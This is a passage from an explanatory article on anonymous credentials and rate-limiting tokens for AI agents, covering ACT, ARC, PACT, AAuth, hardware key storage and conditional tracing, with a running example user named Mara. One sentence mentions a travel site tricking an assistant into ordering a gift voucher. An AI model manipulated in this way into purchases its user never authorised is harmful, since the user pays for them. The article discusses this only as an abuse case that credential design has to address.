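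Neither design is in regular use for agents. Cloudflare built a demonstration in which an MCP server issues an ACT credential valid for three requests. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a set of slides for the Privacy Pass group, that Cloudflare and Google were exploring deploying ACT to rate-limit AI agents.

### Who gets to vouch for an agent?

In April 2026, Rescorla and Barnes published a system designed to let websites tell wanted bots from unwanted ones without learning which bot sent a request. An attester checks that an agent or its operator meets a policy, such as being a registered company or having paid 100 dollars, and signs an ordinary credential. The attester can be an independent organization or the website itself. At each new site, the agent proves in zero knowledge that it has such a credential and receives an ARC credential from the site. The site learns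 only which attester vouched for the agent. Requests beyond the site's limit become linkable.

The design deliberately omits deny lists for individual agents and audits of their behaviour, because both depend on knowing who did what. It also can't stop two agents that visit different sites from exchanging their unused allowances. It now needs a substitute for ARC. ACT is a candidate, but its one-at-a-time rule would change how agents could use it.

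A dishonest issuer can defeat any of these systems by using a different signing key for each user. Mara's tokens would then verify only with her key, so every site that checked one would know it was hers, even though the cryptography was working correctly. Agents can protect themselves by comparing the key they receive with the one others receive, for example through a public log.

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Tarre (2026) reports in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* that PACT would let a website that already knows a user issue anonymous tokens, which the browser could then show to other sites. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) describes it as a proposed design with problems still to solve.

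Mozilla wants an alternative to hardware attestation. Apple's devices have used Private Access Tokens, which use Privacy Pass, since 2022. According to CyberInsider, Mozilla accepts that the tokens protect privacy better than Google's abandoned Web Environment Integrity, but objects that device makers still control the trust behind them, which could make it harder for other browsers and AI agents to operate freely.

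Critics think PACT would create new gatekeepers. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) argues that archive crawlers, security researchers, RSS readers and Tor users have no issuer to vouch for them. It also predicts that people will farm and sell tokens, and that the remedy will be hardware attestation after all. The concern about farming is well founded, because the unlinkability that protects Mara also protects a seller of tokens. How much exclusion matters depends on how sites treat visitors without a token. Limiting them to a slower rate would do little harm, but if sites turn them away, an assistant that Mara compiled herself may be unable to search for fares.

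### Keeping an anonymous credential in hardware

The secure chips in phones and laptops mostly support a few ordinary signature algorithms. They generally can't compute a BBS proof or spend an ACT token, so the secret behind these credentials usually has to be kept in software, where malware can copy it. Mara then has to choose between protecting her key in hardware and using a credential that doesn't let services track her.

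One exception is Direct Anonymous Attestation, which is part of the TPM specification. It lets the chip prove that it is a genuine TPM without revealing which one, and it can produce a separate pseudonym for each service. Few applications use it, and it doesn't cover claims such as "under 26".

A more flexible approach keeps the ordinary chip but hides its output. The chip signs the seller's nonce, and the assistant proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature from a key in a valid credential, without revealing the signature, the key or the credential. Longfellow, the proof system that Rescorla and Barnes chose, can do this for ordinary signatures. They think general proofs of this kind take far too much computation to attach to every request, so their agents make one per site and then switch to tokens that take less. Those tokens are also in software, which brings back the original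 problem.

Keeping the key in a chip also limits lending, because Mara can't copy the key for a friend. She could still leave her laptop running and forward the friend's requests through it.

### What the agent provider and person server see

In AAuth, the agent provider sees an installation enrol and renew its tokens. Services check those tokens with the provider's published keys instead of asking the provider, so the provider doesn't learn which services the assistant uses. Mara's person server also must not tell the provider how many services received a revocation, because the number would reveal something about her activity.

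Keeping Mara's destinations out of the tokens hides them from her assistant's provider only if the language model runs on her laptop or at another company. If the provider also runs the model, as many do, it receives the pharmacy's pages as part of the model's input.

The person server sees more through AAuth than the provider does. It receives every authorization request, including the service, the requested access and the mission behind it. Hardt acknowledges that this data is sensitive and makes the server an attractive target. His main defence is that Mara chooses her person server and can move to another one. She could also use two servers, one for health and one for travel. But Hardt's guidance for providers notes that the assistant's identifier is the same at both, so the servers could link her activity if they cooperated. Replacing the durable key gives the assistant a new identifier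 with no history.

Agents' keys are short-lived, so the draft advises services that need lasting evidence to store the signed request and the key when they verify the request. Storing them helps in a dispute over a ticket, but it also preserves the fingerprints that let two shops link their records, so Hardt asks for limits on how long services keep them.

### Unmasking a user after abuse

Conditional tracing keeps users anonymous until they break a rule. Some digital cash schemes do this with simple algebra. Suppose Mara's identity is the number 7 and each token contains its own secret number, here 4. When the assistant spends the token, the seller sends a random challenge $x$, and the assistant replies with

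$$y = 7 + 4x \pmod{11},$$

plus a proof that it calculated $y$ correctly. For $x = 2$, the reply is 4. This reveals nothing about the 7, because for every possible identity there is a secret number that would have given the same reply. If the assistant spends the token again and receives the challenge $x = 3$, the reply is 8. With two points on a line, anyone can work out the line, and with it the 7.

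The scheme's main attraction is that no authority has to decide whether to unmask Mara. But an agent could unmask her by accident. If a reply gets lost and the assistant reuses the token to answer a new challenge, it exposes her. Restoring last week's backup would have the same effect if it contained tokens the assistant had since used. An agent would have to save each reply before sending it and resend exactly that reply after a failure. Rescorla and Barnes chose a milder penalty, in which overuse makes requests linkable to each other but not to a name.

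Checking for double spending also misses some kinds of abuse. An assistant that a travel site has tricked into ordering a gift voucher spends each token only once, as does someone testing stolen passwords within the limit. A group signature scheme addresses such cases by giving a tracing authority a special key that lets it identify the signer of any request. If the ticket seller complains, the authority can examine the evidence and then respond.

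An authority that can identify users who misbehave can also identify everyone who has done nothing wrong. Mara's anonymity would last only until the authority changed its policy, received a court order or had its key stolen. Splitting the key among several organizations that must all agree to a trace reduces the risk from a single dishonest or careless one, but it doesn't protect against a law that binds all of them. Mara could also be punished for something she didn't do, since the credential would be traced to her even if malware had used it.

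A ticket seller can largely avoid the question by accepting anonymous, rate-limited tokens for fare searches, where abuse would at worst waste some computing time, and asking for a pairwise identifier and a separate key when the assistant places an order. Mara has to give her name for the ticket anyway, and the pharmacy learns nothing from the order.
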